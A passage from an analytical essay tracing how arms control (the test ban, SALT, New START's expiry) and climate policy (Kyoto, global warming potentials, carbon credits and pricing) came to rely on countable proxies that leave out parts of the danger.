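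The diplomats narrowed the issue again. A ban on all tests needed a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and by 1963 the Americans were insisting on seven on-site inspections a year while the Soviet Union would accept only three. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. This promise looks much like Selznick's informal co-optation, because the military could have blocked the treaty in the Senate, and it got a say in policy in return for not doing so.

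The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster", and the test counts support both descriptions. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists more than 2,000 tests worldwide, 528 of them in the atmosphere. The treaty ended most atmospheric testing, though France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and some underground explosions leaked radioactive material. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* lists 1,030 American tests, 815 of them underground, and 715 Soviet tests, 496 of them underground. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty, so roughly 494 of its 715 tests came afterwards. The United States conducted about 330 tests before the signing and about 700 after.

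Boyer points out that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is slightly misleading, because neither superpower tested for most of the period between November 1958 and September 1961. A comparison with 1962 would mislead in the other direction, because testing surged after the pause and the two countries conducted about 175 tests between them that year. Over the whole period, the American average rose from about 18 tests a year before the treaty to about 24 a year after it.

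Meanwhile, public concern about nuclear war collapsed. In 1959, according to Boyer, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63 percent of people mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but it attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

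It is harder to say whether the treaty caused this. Boyer gives five reasons for the decline. First, the treaties and the thaw in the Cold War made war look less likely. Second, the danger felt less immediate once the explosions were out of sight. Civilian nuclear power also gave the atom a friendlier image. Deterrence theory, which held that the weapons existed to prevent their own use, was both reassuring and hard to follow. The Vietnam War and the student radicals of the New Left drew activists to other causes. The treaty contributed directly to the first two.

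The timing suggests that the treaty contributed more than the Vietnam War to the earliest part of the decline. The Student Peace Union broke up nearly a year before the major American escalation of February 1965. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that Americans had turned to other things. He attributed this to the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the treaty and vague signs of better relations with Moscow. More direct evidence comes from a 1963 manifesto by Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left group, which cited the test ban as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The group focused on poverty and American intervention abroad.

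But the polls cannot be used to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the thaw that made it possible. SANE had also been quarrelling with its student members since 1960, when its board excluded communists. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds another cause, exhaustion after a decade of campaigning. Abroad, the Easter marches against the bomb kept growing for a while, from about 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 to half a million in 20 countries in 1964, which would be odd if the treaty had persuaded everyone that the danger was over. The treaty probably sped up a decline that the thaw had started. It also put the tests, which had kept reviving people's fear, out of sight.

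Boyer concedes that the decline in fear had "a certain rational basis", because war did seem less likely after 1963. But the treaty left out most of what mattered to the risk of catastrophe. Fallout from tests harmed people's health, but only a war could kill hundreds of millions. Both sides kept improving their warheads through underground testing, including by making them small enough for a single missile to carry several.

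### What a launcher can carry

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences to two sites on each side. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for offensive missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The treaty text and official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) list 1,054 American launchers on land and an estimated 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, if they scrapped older launchers in exchange.

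Launchers were a convenient proxy because satellites can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The agreement set no limit on warheads, and its fourth article allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles.

The Americans were already doing this. The new Minuteman III could carry three warheads and send each to a different target, an arrangement known as MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle". The Space Force's *2nd Gen Ballistic Missiles* records 450 Minuteman II and 550 Minuteman III missiles in place by the end of 1975. With the 54 older Titan II missiles, the American land-based force looked like this:

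| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| All | 1,054 | | 2,154 |

Before the change, 1,054 launchers held 1,054 warheads. Giving 550 of them two extra warheads each added 1,100, which more than doubled the number of warheads without any new silos. Spaceline's *Minuteman III Fact Sheet* confirms the Minuteman part of the total, giving a peak of 2,100 warheads. It also dates the first Minuteman III squadron to December 1970, so some of the increase came before the agreement, which permitted the rest. The increase at sea was larger, because the navy fitted 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, which usually carried about ten warheads each.

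The omission was serious even by the standards of Schelling and Halperin, who did not object to large numbers as such. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it hits, and so gains nothing. With three warheads on each, 100 missiles can aim two warheads at each of 150 silos. This gives both sides more reason to strike first, and to fire early to avoid losing their missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" a few years earlier.

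He and his colleagues had reasons for leaving it out at the time. *SALT 1*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, notes that the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year. A freeze on launchers therefore restrained the Soviet build-up without limiting the American multiple-warhead programme. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* also blames a delay of about a year in opening the talks. During that delay the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years before the Soviet Union did. After that, Washington had a lead to protect and Moscow did not want to accept permanent inferiority. In 1970 each side proposed a ban on multiple warheads with conditions that the other was certain to reject.

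In that case, the sponsors narrowed the issue for military advantage. Senator Henry Jackson thought SALT I too generous to Moscow, and in 1973 the Nixon administration, partly to appease him, replaced most of ACDA's senior officials and cut its budget by about a third. This threat to the agency's survival does not support the critics' theory, because it came a year after the agreement and could not have caused the agreement's omissions. It may well have made the agency more timid afterwards, but in 1999 the government folded ACDA into the State Department anyway.

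Negotiators acknowledged that launchers were only part of the issue. The official commentary called the agreement a "holding action", and the text committed both sides to further talks. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed no more than 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The Senate never approved it, but both governments largely kept to it until 1986. START I in 1991 limited warheads, using an agreed number for each type of missile. New START in 2010 counted the warheads actually on each missile and let inspectors check. The proxy improved a good deal, but this took almost forty years, and the warheads of the 1970s were deployed long before any treaty counted them.

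### The Freeze reaches Congress

Public interest in nuclear weapons revived around 1980. The Senate had shelved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the new Reagan administration talked about being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. The sociologist Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that large movements typically become possible at such moments, when experts who are losing an argument inside government appeal to people outside it.

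Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, gave the movement its demand. Her 1980 *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. This Nuclear Freeze would have closed the gaps in both earlier agreements by covering underground tests and warheads. The demand was simple enough to fit on a placard, and opponents could not easily call it surrender because it also bound the Soviet Union. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it.

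In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but with an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and some members who had voted for the freeze also voted for the missile. The Senate rejected the resolution in October. Walter Mondale endorsed the freeze as the Democratic candidate for president in 1984 and lost 49 states.

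Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, traces this to the way the American constitution divides power. Challengers can enter institutions fairly easily and find many places to take part, and the effect is to "fragment, coopt, and dissipate" their movements. Meyer calls the components of this process marginalization, depoliticization and institutionalization. Something like each happened to the Freeze. Politicians took up its mildest version, which left people who wanted disarmament on the edge of the debate. The argument moved from whether to stop the arms race to how to verify a halt, where experts had the advantage. Many organisers became lobbyists and election workers.

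The government also changed its behaviour. From 1982 President Reagan repeatedly said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and his administration opened talks on strategic weapons. Meyer therefore rejects Downs's idea that the public simply gets bored. He argues that people stop marching when institutions seem able to manage the problem again. *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* (Meyer and Imig, 1993) argues more generally that the political space for a cause shrinks when governments satisfy activists' concerns or public attention shifts.

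If this is right, the Freeze did not get what it demanded but may still have achieved something valuable. Meyer credits it with helping to restore arms control, which he argues gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for reform. Historians such as Paul Lettow give more credit to Reagan's long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. Reagan's language softened just as the movement was growing, which fits Meyer's view quite well. But at Reykjavik in 1986 he and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, which went much further than a politician would have gone merely to quieten protesters.

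### Did arms control protect the arms race?

Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks, made the classic case against this kind of arms control in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). Myrdal thought the superpowers were using negotiations to regulate their rivalry and keep other countries subordinate. In a passage that Boyer quotes, Myrdal wrote that SALT had "institutionalized" the competition and that "by no stretch of the imagination can this be called arms limitation". Meyer similarly argues that the institutionalisation of arms control "has helped protect the arms race from political movements".

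Neil Cooper argues in *Putting Disarmament Back in the Frame* (2006) that arms limitation after the Cold War was lopsided. Powerful states were strict about the weapons of governments they distrusted and about a few stigmatised types, such as landmines, but rarely questioned their own arsenals or arms exports. Officials could then report steady progress in arms control while the largest arsenals dropped out of the discussion.

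Myrdal's case looked very strong for a decade. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I and about 70,000 in 1986, although both governments had mostly respected the limits on launchers. Since then the total has fallen by more than 80 percent, to the 12,000 or so that Meyer gives, held by nine countries. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and START I cut the two sides' long-range forces. These reductions are hard to reconcile with the claim that arms control existed only to protect the arms race.

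It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the treaties. Gorbachev's change of policy and then the end of the Soviet Union removed most of the reasons for having 70,000 warheads. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. But the long-range cuts required agreed definitions, exchanges of data and people who knew how to verify a missile's destruction, all of which two decades of tedious talks had produced. Meyer judges arms control harshly but cannot envision disarmament without such tools. This is reasonably good evidence for the defenders of standing bodies, although the negotiators had to wait for political leaders who wanted cuts.

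The total number of warheads is also a proxy, and it makes the danger look smaller than it is. Twelve thousand warheads are more than enough to destroy the countries that own them, and part of the recent decline comes from dismantling weapons that armed forces had already retired. The total also doesn't show whether either side could gain by striking first, the danger that worried Schelling and Halperin.

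### A ban from outside the old forums

The Geneva committee that debated the McCloy–Zorin principles of 1961 grew into today's Conference on Disarmament, whose remit still includes complete disarmament. The Conference and its predecessors negotiated treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological and chemical weapons, as well as most of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force. The Conference works by consensus, so any member can block it, and it has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Critics who believe that a broader body could have lasted can point out that it has survived for sixty years and produced several treaties, but it has done very little in the last thirty.

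At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons deliberately returned to presenting these weapons as a potential catastrophe. They discussed what a single explosion would do to a city and its hospitals, and how the smoke from a larger war might ruin harvests around the world. In July 2017, at a UN conference where no single state could block the result, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members.

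No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Supporters hope that the treaty will gradually make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for landmines and chemical weapons. Opponents reply that it leaves for later most of the details of verification, the issue that defeated Baruch and McCloy. Its members could describe the danger in full because they had no nuclear arsenals to defend, but they also had no warheads to give up, so the treaty has not yet removed any.

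It may have done more to advance knowledge of the effects of nuclear war. In December 2024, at the urging of some of the same governments, the UN General Assembly created an independent panel of 21 scientists to carry out the first UN study of those effects since the 1980s. France, Russia and Britain voted against it. The panel is due to report in 2027.

### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*,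 a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

Those six months produced no agreement. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had turned down the offer because it wanted an improved treaty that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

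For now, the greater danger is that countries will put more warheads on existing missiles, as they did in the 1970s, rather than rush to build new ones. The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert with one warhead each, and many could carry more again. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, relays an accusation by Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, that Washington is ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and nuclear weapons to some of its bombers. Gatilov is not a neutral source, but he also acknowledged that the Americans had not announced an increase.

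On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, and announced no negotiations on limits. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher (2026) notes with some scorn in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier.

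If the critics are right, narrow, countable work should outlive the fear of catastrophe. But the limits and inspections have gone, and leaders still use the language of catastrophe. Boyer quotes a journalist who wrote in 1976 that if a politician spoke of a "nuclear sword of Damocles", as Kennedy once had, people would dismiss the phrase as an anachronism. Xi used it again in Shenzhen, where he called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. China has more than 600 warheads and is rapidly adding to them, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026).

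## Climate policy and the counting of emissions

Climate diplomats borrowed heavily from arms control. In *Time to Ditch Kyoto*, a 2007 essay in *Nature*, Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics and Steve Rayner of Oxford complained that the designers of the first climate targets had treated tonnes of carbon dioxide like nuclear stockpiles, which states could cut by verified amounts on a fixed timetable. The comparison is a little unfair, because carbon dioxide emissions determine most of the warming, whereas limits on launchers left out the warheads. But governments have also used the tonne as a unit of exchange and to define what climate policy is about, and it works much less well for those purposes.

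### From "dangerous interference" to national targets

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in May 1992, began by defining its goal in terms of danger. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits members to stabilising greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They should do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, while protecting food production and sustainable economic development.

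The convention doesn't define "dangerous". *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a 2005 review by Michael Oppenheimer and Annie Petsonk, shows that different examples of dangerous change imply different limits on warming. The limit also depends on who is in danger, since a rise in sea level that costs Rotterdam some money could make an atoll uninhabitable. Governments did not agree on a temperature limit until 2010, but they started counting emissions almost at once.

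The convention requires every member to publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions. Officials rarely measure the gases directly, and instead multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For example, they multiply the tonnes of coal that power stations burn by the carbon dioxide each tonne releases, or the number of dairy cows by the methane a cow belches in a year. A national total covers what people emit inside the country's borders. It leaves out emissions from international flights and shipping, from making imported goods, and from burning exported fuel.

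The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used these inventories to set limits. Industrialised countries agreed to bring their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. A country that expected to miss its limit could buy spare allowances from another industrialised country or pay for a project to cut emissions there. It could also pay for a project in a developing country, which had no limit, through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Each project earned one credit for every tonne of emissions it claimed to have saved.

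*Carbon trading*, a 2007 review by the economist Cameron Hepburn, describes the dispute over these mechanisms. Supporters expected lower costs to make stricter targets politically possible. Opponents expected dubious projects and "hot air" to replace serious action. "Hot air" meant the spare allowances of countries such as Russia and Ukraine, whose economies had collapsed after 1990.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol had met their emissions limits, and that only nine had needed to buy credits or allowances to do it. But the United States never ratified the protocol, much of the reduction came from the economic collapse in post-communist countries, and the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

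The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national limits with pledges that each country writes for itself. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. The agreement also calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which is the origin of net-zero pledges. A country at net zero may still burn some oil if it removes as much carbon dioxide from the air as the oil emits. Companies often use a looser version, in which they pay others to emit less.

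### One unit for different gases

A limit on six gases needs an exchange rate between them. A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but it disappears much sooner. The usual rate is the global warming potential, which scientists calculate as follows:

1. Imagine releasing one tonne of methane today.
2. Estimate how much of it remains each year. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so less than a fifth is left after 20 years and practically none after 100.
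3. Multiply each year's remainder by the heat that a tonne of methane traps in a year.
4. Add up the results over a chosen number of years.
5. Do the same for one tonne of carbon dioxide, of which about 40 percent is still in the air after a century.
6. Divide the methane total by the carbon dioxide total.

Multiplying tonnes of methane by the result gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e.

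The latest values come from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel. One tonne of methane from fossil fuels equals 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 82.5 tonnes over 20 years. (Methane from cattle, rice fields and rubbish has slightly lower values, about 27 and 80, because its carbon came out of the air fairly recently.) Methane seems to matter less over longer periods because most of the gas is gone by year 20, so its running total grows by only about a fifth between then and year 100, while carbon dioxide's more than triples.

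This choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a coal plant emits 900 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a gas plant emits 400. The gas plant burns about 145 grams of methane per kilowatt-hour, and another 7.25 grams, or 5 percent of that amount, leaks before reaching the plant.

| Grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour | Coal | Gas, 100-year value | Gas, 20-year value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from burning | 900 | 400 | 400 |
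| Leaked methane, converted | not counted | 216 | 598 |
| Total | 900 | 616 | 998 |

In this example, gas is about a third cleaner than coal over a century but about a tenth dirtier over 20 years. The comparison makes coal look better than it is because it leaves out the methane that coal mines release. Average leakage in the United States is probably closer to 2 or 3 percent, and at that rate gas is cleaner over both periods, though surveys have found far higher rates in some oil and gas fields.

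Scientists cannot determine from physics which period is right. People who worry about the temperature in the 2040s have reason to use the 20-year value, while those who worry about the next century have reason to use the 100-year one. In 1990 the IPCC offered 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion. Kyoto's negotiators chose 100 years and the Paris rules kept it, but New York State used 20 years in its 2019 climate law.

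The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2009), in *Making things the same*, studied how carbon markets came to depend on numbers like these. *A review of carbon accounting in the social and environmental accounting literature* (Ascui 2014) summarises his argument that meters, power plants and "black-boxed" concepts such as global warming potential together let a trader offset an emission of one gas in one country with a cut in a different gas in another. A concept is black-boxed when people use it without examining how it works. The IPCC raised its 100-year global warming potential for methane from 21 in 1995 to 28 in 2013, so a country that adopted the new value would report a third more methane, in carbon dioxide equivalent, even if its actual emissions had not changed.

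Under Kyoto's exchange rate, one tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of a refrigerant, counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories could destroy the gas very cheaply, and the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that they could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying it as from selling the refrigerant. Buyers stood to pay up to 4.7 billion euros for reductions that governments could have funded directly for less than 100 million. Lambert Schneider later studied 19 HFC-23 projects and found two plants that had produced less of the gas during periods when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it.

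MacKenzie did not conclude that environmentalists should reject carbon markets. Ascui describes him as optimistic that they can improve if enough people from different professions and countries scrutinise them. The HFC-23 affair partly supports this optimism, since the European Union barred HFC-23 credits from its market in 2013 after researchers and campaigners exposed the problem.

### What the count pushed aside

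Eva Lövbrand and Johannes Stripple, two Swedish political scientists, ask how the climate became something that officials could administer. *Making climate change governable* (2011) examines three objects of carbon accounting: sinks (such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide), tradable credits, and personal carbon budgets. *Disrupting the public-private distinction* (2012) examines the "calculative practices" behind carbon markets, including caps, performance standards and verification techniques. On this view, accounting helps to create the thing it records. Once a forest has a number attached, a ministry can report on it and trade against it, but the number may leave out the concerns of people who live there.

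Steig (2025), in *Governing the Climate in the Paris Era*, reviews this tradition's research and its political criticism that governments can raise their ambitions within the existing framework and still ignore "the root causes of the climate crisis". That criticism is too vague to test as stated, but some of the omissions behind it are specific.

The clearest example is the supply of fossil fuels. Burning Norway's exported oil and gas releases roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as Norway emits at home, and almost none of it appears in the Norwegian inventory. This makes sense as accounting, because the countries that burn the fuel already count the emissions. If every country had a strict cap, producers would lose their customers anyway. But most countries have no such cap, so new oil fields lower the price of oil and encourage people to burn more.

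The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels, and they are still an awkward subject in climate policy. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes a September 2026 report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for making only one passing reference to phasing them out. The UNEP report also left out the process on the transition away from fossil fuels that more than 50 countries had started at the previous year's climate summit.

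Land posed the opposite problem, because governments had strong reasons to count it generously. Dooley and Gupta (2016), in *Governing by expertise*, explain that the convention and the Kyoto Protocol had only partially included emissions from land, and that the Paris Agreement made it possible to rely on land more than ever before. A tonne of carbon in a forest counts the same as a tonne in a coal seam, even though the forest may burn down and the coal will stay underground if nobody digs it up.

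The common unit also hides why people emit. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected to adding the methane from poor farmers' rice fields and draught cattle to the carbon dioxide from cars in Europe and North America. A farmer who stops growing rice may go hungry, while most drivers have other options. Dalsgaard (2013), in *The commensurability of carbon*, calls this equivalence the most controversial feature of Kyoto's schemes, which could make carbon a universal measure of things that many people regard as morally distinct.

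Prins and Rayner were more interested in what would work. They thought Kyoto had failed on its own terms, and wanted governments to concentrate on the largest emitters, fund energy research on a wartime scale, let carbon markets grow from the bottom up, and spend much more on adaptation, meaning preparation for the warming that will happen anyway. Earlier in 2007, with Roger Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz, they had argued that adaptation had become almost taboo among campaigners, who feared that preparing for warming would look like giving in to it.

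They have turned out to be largely right about technology. UNEP's 2026 assessment, excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts. German subsidies and Chinese factories did far more for solar power than CDM credits did. But Germany paid those subsidies partly because of climate targets, so research spending and emission targets are not complete alternatives.

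Little evidence suggests that the convention's secretariat narrowed the issue to ensure its own survival. The main pressure to narrow it came from governments. American negotiators wanted a treaty that covered several gases and allowed emissions trading, partly because a domestic market in sulphur dioxide permits had cut acid rain cheaply. European governments distrusted trading but accepted it to keep the United States in. Fossil fuel exporters could block decisions because the convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule and decide by consensus.

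The concessions did not keep the United States involved. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set limits for rich countries without new commitments for developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the convention itself.

Meanwhile the agenda widened again. Kyoto's Adaptation Fund was first financed by a 2 percent levy on CDM credits, so the carbon market funded some of the adaptation work it had supposedly displaced. Members agreed in 2022 to create a fund for "loss and damage", the harm countries can no longer avoid, and in 2023 they called for a transition away from fossil fuels. This weakens the claim that a body must keep its subject narrow to survive, though governments have added new subjects much faster than they have funded them.

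### Why a carbon price works better than a credit

Emissions caps and offset credits are both counted in tonnes, but they count different things. Under a cap, inspectors can meter what comes out of a chimney or calculate it from fuel bills. A credit represents a tonne that somebody would have emitted without the offset project, which can't be metered.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimated what share of carbon credits represented real emission reductions. They searched nearly 65,000 papers and kept 14 studies, covering 2,346 projects, that compared the projects with a credible alternative, such as similar forests outside the scheme. They then divided the reductions found in these studies by the credits the projects had received.

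| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management in the United States | No statistically significant reduction |

The studies covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of those the main programmes had issued, and 812 million of them probably represented no real reduction in emissions. HFC-23 projects performed best, despite having the most notorious perverse incentives, because the factories destroyed most of the gas they claimed, although buyers paid an absurd price for it.

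The failures had ordinary causes. American forest owners could earn credits for holding more carbon than the regional average, so the scheme attracted owners who had been cutting fewer trees for decades and did not need to change anything. Chinese wind farms earned most of their income from electricity, and even without credit income, those that received credits would have been no less profitable than those that did not. In a randomised trial of 187 Indian households, 40 percent of those that received an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and firewood use did not fall significantly.

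Probst and colleagues may have slightly underestimated the share of credits that were real, because they counted statistically insignificant reductions as zero. Results also depend heavily on the comparison group. For the same 26 deforestation projects, one team estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits were real and another estimated 18.5 percent. The 16 percent figure could also be too high, because most of the studies covered only some of the ways a project's reductions can be overstated. It would have to be very wrong for the true share to be acceptable.

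Even so, bad credits have added less to warming than one might expect from the scandal around them. The main programmes have issued about 5.2 billion credits, equal to about 9 percent of one year's global emissions. The larger worry is verifying future removals, because UNEP's most ambitious remaining route back to 1.5°C requires permanently removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, roughly 60 times the number of credits ever issued. Offsetting is also limited because "everybody cannot offset", a point Ascui quotes from a study of New Zealand's airlines and tourism.

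Carbon pricing has a better record. A 2024 meta-analysis by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. Each evaluation compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of what they would have been without it. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by 5 to 21 percent, even though most prices were low. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4 to 15 percent.

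These evaluations also rely on a counterfactual, but they deserve more trust than a developer's baseline because independent researchers made the estimates afterwards and nobody was paid according to the result. A company under a carbon tax pays for its actual emissions, so the tax doesn't require an estimate of what the company would have emitted otherwise. But a 15 percent cut is modest when emissions have to reach net zero, and carbon prices cover only a little over a quarter of the world's emissions.

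### How closely tonnes track the danger

The strongest defence of counting carbon dioxide comes from physics. Around 2009 several research groups found that the warming it causes depends almost entirely on the total amount people have ever emitted, and hardly on when they emitted it. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also become less able to absorb carbon and heat, and these effects roughly cancel.

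The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People had emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and the end of 2019, which gives 1.08°C, almost exactly the 1.07°C of warming that scientists attributed to human activity. (The match is partly luck, because heat from other greenhouse gases and cooling from air pollution happened to be about equal.)

Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions predict warming better than any count of missiles predicted the risk of war. Discovering this relationship also improved climate policy. A target of 5 percent below 1990 levels suggests that the remaining 95 percent is acceptable, but if warming depends on cumulative emissions, it continues until net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Net zero corrected a weakness in an earlier measure, as later nuclear treaties did by counting warheads. Scientists working with the existing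 institutions made the climate correction.

Scientists can also use the relationship in reverse to calculate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches a given level. Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) reports UNEP's estimate that only 130 billion tonnes, about three years of emissions, could still be emitted if warming was to stay within 1.5°C. A year later UNEP declared that staying within that limit was no longer possible. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C even on the best remaining route. That route would require global emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that those pledges would lead to 2.6°C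 of warming this century, and UNEP expects 2.8°C under current policies.

This is fairly good evidence that a body with a narrow measure can still raise the alarm. UNEP depends on governments for its money, yet it has told them in seventeen annual reports that they are failing. But the reports have not led many governments to make adequate pledges, and some have learned to look good by setting weak targets. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose targets that allowed much higher emissions than they were already heading for.

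The physical defence applies to carbon dioxide but only partly to the combined total of all gases. A country that emits the same amount of carbon dioxide every year adds to warming every year. A cattle herd of constant size adds much less, because its new methane mostly replaces old methane that is breaking down. In 2018 Myles Allen and colleagues proposed a different conversion, GWP*, that accounts for this. Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected that applying it to single countries would reward those that already had large herds and penalise poor countries whose herds were growing. In 2025 New Zealand's government announced a weaker target for methane from farming and waste, 14 to 24 percent below 2017 levels by 2050 instead of 24 to 47 percent, on the principle that such methane should cause no additional warming.

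Adding all emissions together can also make a bad year look acceptable. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e, very slightly less than in 2024. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose again, but emissions from land fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because there were fewer wildfires, and this more than offset the increases elsewhere.

The warming caused by a given amount of emissions is also very uncertain. The IPCC's likely range for 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is 0.27 to 0.63°C, so the high end is more than twice the low end. The worst outcomes lie near the top of this range or above it, where climate scientists have done relatively little work.

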